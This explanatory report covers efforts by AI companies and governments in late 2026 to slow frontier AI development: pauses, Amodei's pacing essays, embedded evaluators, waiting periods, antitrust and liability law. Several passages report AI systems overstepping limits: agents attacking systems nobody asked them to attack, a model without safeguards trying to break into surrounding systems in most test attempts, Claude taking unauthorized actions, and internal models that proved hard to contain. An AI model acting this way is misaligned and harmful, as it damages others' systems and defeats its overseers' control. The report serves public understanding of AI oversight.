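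OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company went ahead. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it never published the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the precautions added.

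The precautions also required ongoing use of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skips the monitoring can do more research with the same chips.

Anthropic said on August 14 that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. On September 1, it disclosed that it had nevertheless stopped some work after its own security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some hacking tests. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, who had to meet set security goals before returning to their old jobs.

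Both companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses were more than publicity. They were also short, and each company decided when to end its own. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

### September to November 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later, Elon Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

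Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that researchers could learn much more from current models, so developers could make good use of extra time.

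The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
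- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Six days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model before its stock market listing to counter Astra's success. One source said the company was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Reuters did not name the model. Four days after the report, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

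This did not strictly contradict the essay. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe, not as stopping work or keeping to a particular schedule. But that definition makes it hard to show that a company has broken its word, because the company can always say it took enough time.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them independent oversight at board level and checks by evaluators from outside the company. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described the accord as only a start, while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, credited Trump with getting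 the companies to accept responsibility. The same day, OpenAI held its annual developers' event and launched GPT-6.1 Sol and its dots agents.

Launches became more frequent after the September essay. Under the narrow rule used earlier to count major models, OpenAI and Anthropic made 12 launches from January 1 to September 12, or one every 21 days. They made at least seven from September 13 to November 30, or one every 11 days. The September models must have been nearly finished before Amodei wrote the essay, so they are little evidence of his influence. By November both companies had had two months to change their plans, but each still released a new version of its most expensive line. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later.

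Some models came out later or reached fewer people. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first, and OpenAI reportedly spent an extra month fixing the model that became GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies became more willing to hold back a particular model, but the time between releases did not increase.

### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei announced more specific measures on November 30. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company first wanted to protect its model weights better and make more progress on alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work.

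Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time.

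Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, a summary by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026). Parekh adds that Amodei calls the pause and the company's other measures experiments, not permanent commitments. By December 5 the pause was less than a week old, too short to affect any count of launches.

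The six-week delay is large compared with the gap between rivals, but it offsets only part of the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, progress that once took 52 weeks would take 26, or 32 with the delay.

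Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but the increase does not support the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down together

Every company in a slowdown can gain by secretly keeping its usual pace while the others wait. The others know this, so they need a way to check that it has slowed down.

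Outsiders can see when a company launches a model, but they cannot easily see when it starts pretraining or how its staff use an unreleased model. A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. The rules can be hard to apply even inside the company. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator would need records of who used the new model and for what purpose. Safety work is exempt, but some experiments make a model both safer and more capable, so it can be unclear whether they qualify.

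Competition law is another obstacle to delaying releases. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to launch later, customers get fewer products and wait longer for them, the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

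European law is somewhat more permissive toward agreements between competitors. The European Commission once let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models because it judged that the savings and environmental benefits outweighed the loss of competition.

American companies can still legally petition for a law together, as in the open letter, and they can usually share safety research and agree on technical standards. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. The White House accord would probably not protect companies that used it to agree on launch dates, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price agreement by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. A delay required by Congress would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather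 than an agreement with its rivals.

Amodei accepts that the plan is limited because Chinese developers would be outside any agreement among American companies. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, yet he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research.

If the American lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American companies can delay reaching any given level of ability by up to eight months and still get there first. A two-year delay would require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. Amodei therefore also wants tighter export controls on chips.

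The true limit may be somewhat looser, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. But the lead varies from task to task, and a government might not accept losing it in hacking or military work even if it stayed ahead overall. The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed their new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

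### Three objections to pacing

Sacks objects that a slowdown would help China and that the companies asking for one want rules that protect them from competition. Within hours of the September essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In August he had complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

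According to Fortune, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. His answer is fair for most start-ups, but less so for a small company that reaches the frontier and then faces the same tests as a large one. Anthropic's measures in November partly met Sacks's challenge, since the company delayed its own model without a law requiring it to, but they do not address the point about China.

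Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to who would be in charge of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one that is trying to catch up, and it can present decisions it would have made anyway as caution.

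Amodei replies that outsiders should verify the promises and that governments should eventually require them. He went further in his November essay, calling for mandatory tests by the government or by organisations it licenses. But Anthropic wrote the proposal and chose its own waiting period, so Karpf's objection will apply until somebody outside the industry sets the limits.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as builders of nuclear power stations and makers of medicines must. On this view, a company can wait six weeks and still not know whether its model is safe, and if it already has convincing evidence, it has no reason to wait.

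Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Amodei's proposed law would block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety. These proposals differ from Russell's in how much evidence of safety they demand. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so Russell's standard would keep the most capable ones off the market for now. Amodei considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

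### How each remedy changes the incentive

The earlier invented example of a company deciding how long to test a model can also show the effects of different remedies. The company has three rivals, loses $28 million each week it delays release, and pays for 10% of any harm its model causes.

| Remedy | What changes for the company | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 |
| Stronger liability | It pays for 50% of any harm | 3 |
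| The same delay for all four companies | Waiting no longer loses customers to rivals | 4 |
| The same delay, but one rival ignores it | Waiting loses customers to that rival only | 2 |

A common delay works best here because it removes most of the disadvantage of waiting. But if a single rival stays out, the extra testing falls from three weeks to one, which is why the China objection and verification matter so much.

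**Embedded evaluators** make it harder for a company to hide a skipped test or a broken promise. They don't make speed less profitable, so they help only if someone acts on what they find, such as a customer, a court or another company that has also promised to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, companies can keep an agreement to slow down only if rivals can't hide new models for long. Good evaluators would shorten the time a model could stay hidden.

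The first arrangements are modest, and OpenAI's give outsiders less access than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also noted this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI under agreed limits on what they can see. Apollo may describe those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's alignment tests. OpenAI does not have to renew either project.

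**A waiting period before internal use** reduces the reward for finishing a model first, because a company can't immediately use the model to build the next one. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would remove about 12% of the time in which each model could help develop its successor. A 60-day wait would remove half, and a 90-day wait three quarters. Research would slow by less than that, because the company could keep using the previous model. The company could also sell the new model during the wait, so the rule would delay the next model more than the current launch. The rule would need a clear definition of a significantly better model, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

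**Liability** makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes but lets it choose when to launch. It suits harms that a court can trace to the company and that the company can afford to pay for. Ordinary negligence and product liability law already apply to AI in the United States, but courts are still working out how. In the European Union, a revised directive that treats software as a product is due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent.

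Laws can require every company to run the same tests, which protects careful developers from less careful competitors. How much these laws slow releases depends on whether they require particular results or only paperwork.

### The law in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status on December 5, 2026 | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
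| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No, but the state can seek fines |
| US federal vetting | Voluntary | Not by itself |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Yes, if testers found serious problems |
| Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | Yes, by outlawing the most advanced AI |

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do so. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require approval before a launch or set a minimum testing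 period, but the possibility of a large fine or of having to withdraw a model gives companies a reason to finish their tests before release.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law therefore allows the clauses that refer to rivals. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a leading company might lose by launching a week late.

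OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under the California and EU laws. It also keeps a separate, wider Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework without breaking California's law.

No federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release. The June 2026 order provides for voluntary vetting, but by mid-August the government had not published the details. Officials have still used other powers to stop sales. In June, the White House used national security authority to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a technique that allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that the technique revealed only minor flaws that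 were already known. The ban showed that the government can act quickly, but it was a poor substitute for a testing law because companies had no published standard to meet and could not plan for the decision.

Amodei's November essay proposed a fuller system for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Outside testers could block internal training as well as launches. The law would also require embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, and safety improvements to match each major gain in ability. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. No such system had become law by December 5. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

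### Doubts inside the companies

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

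The employees had seen evidence that the public had not, so their doubts are worth taking seriously. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others said that training should stop. Amodei did not go that far in the essay he published six days later.
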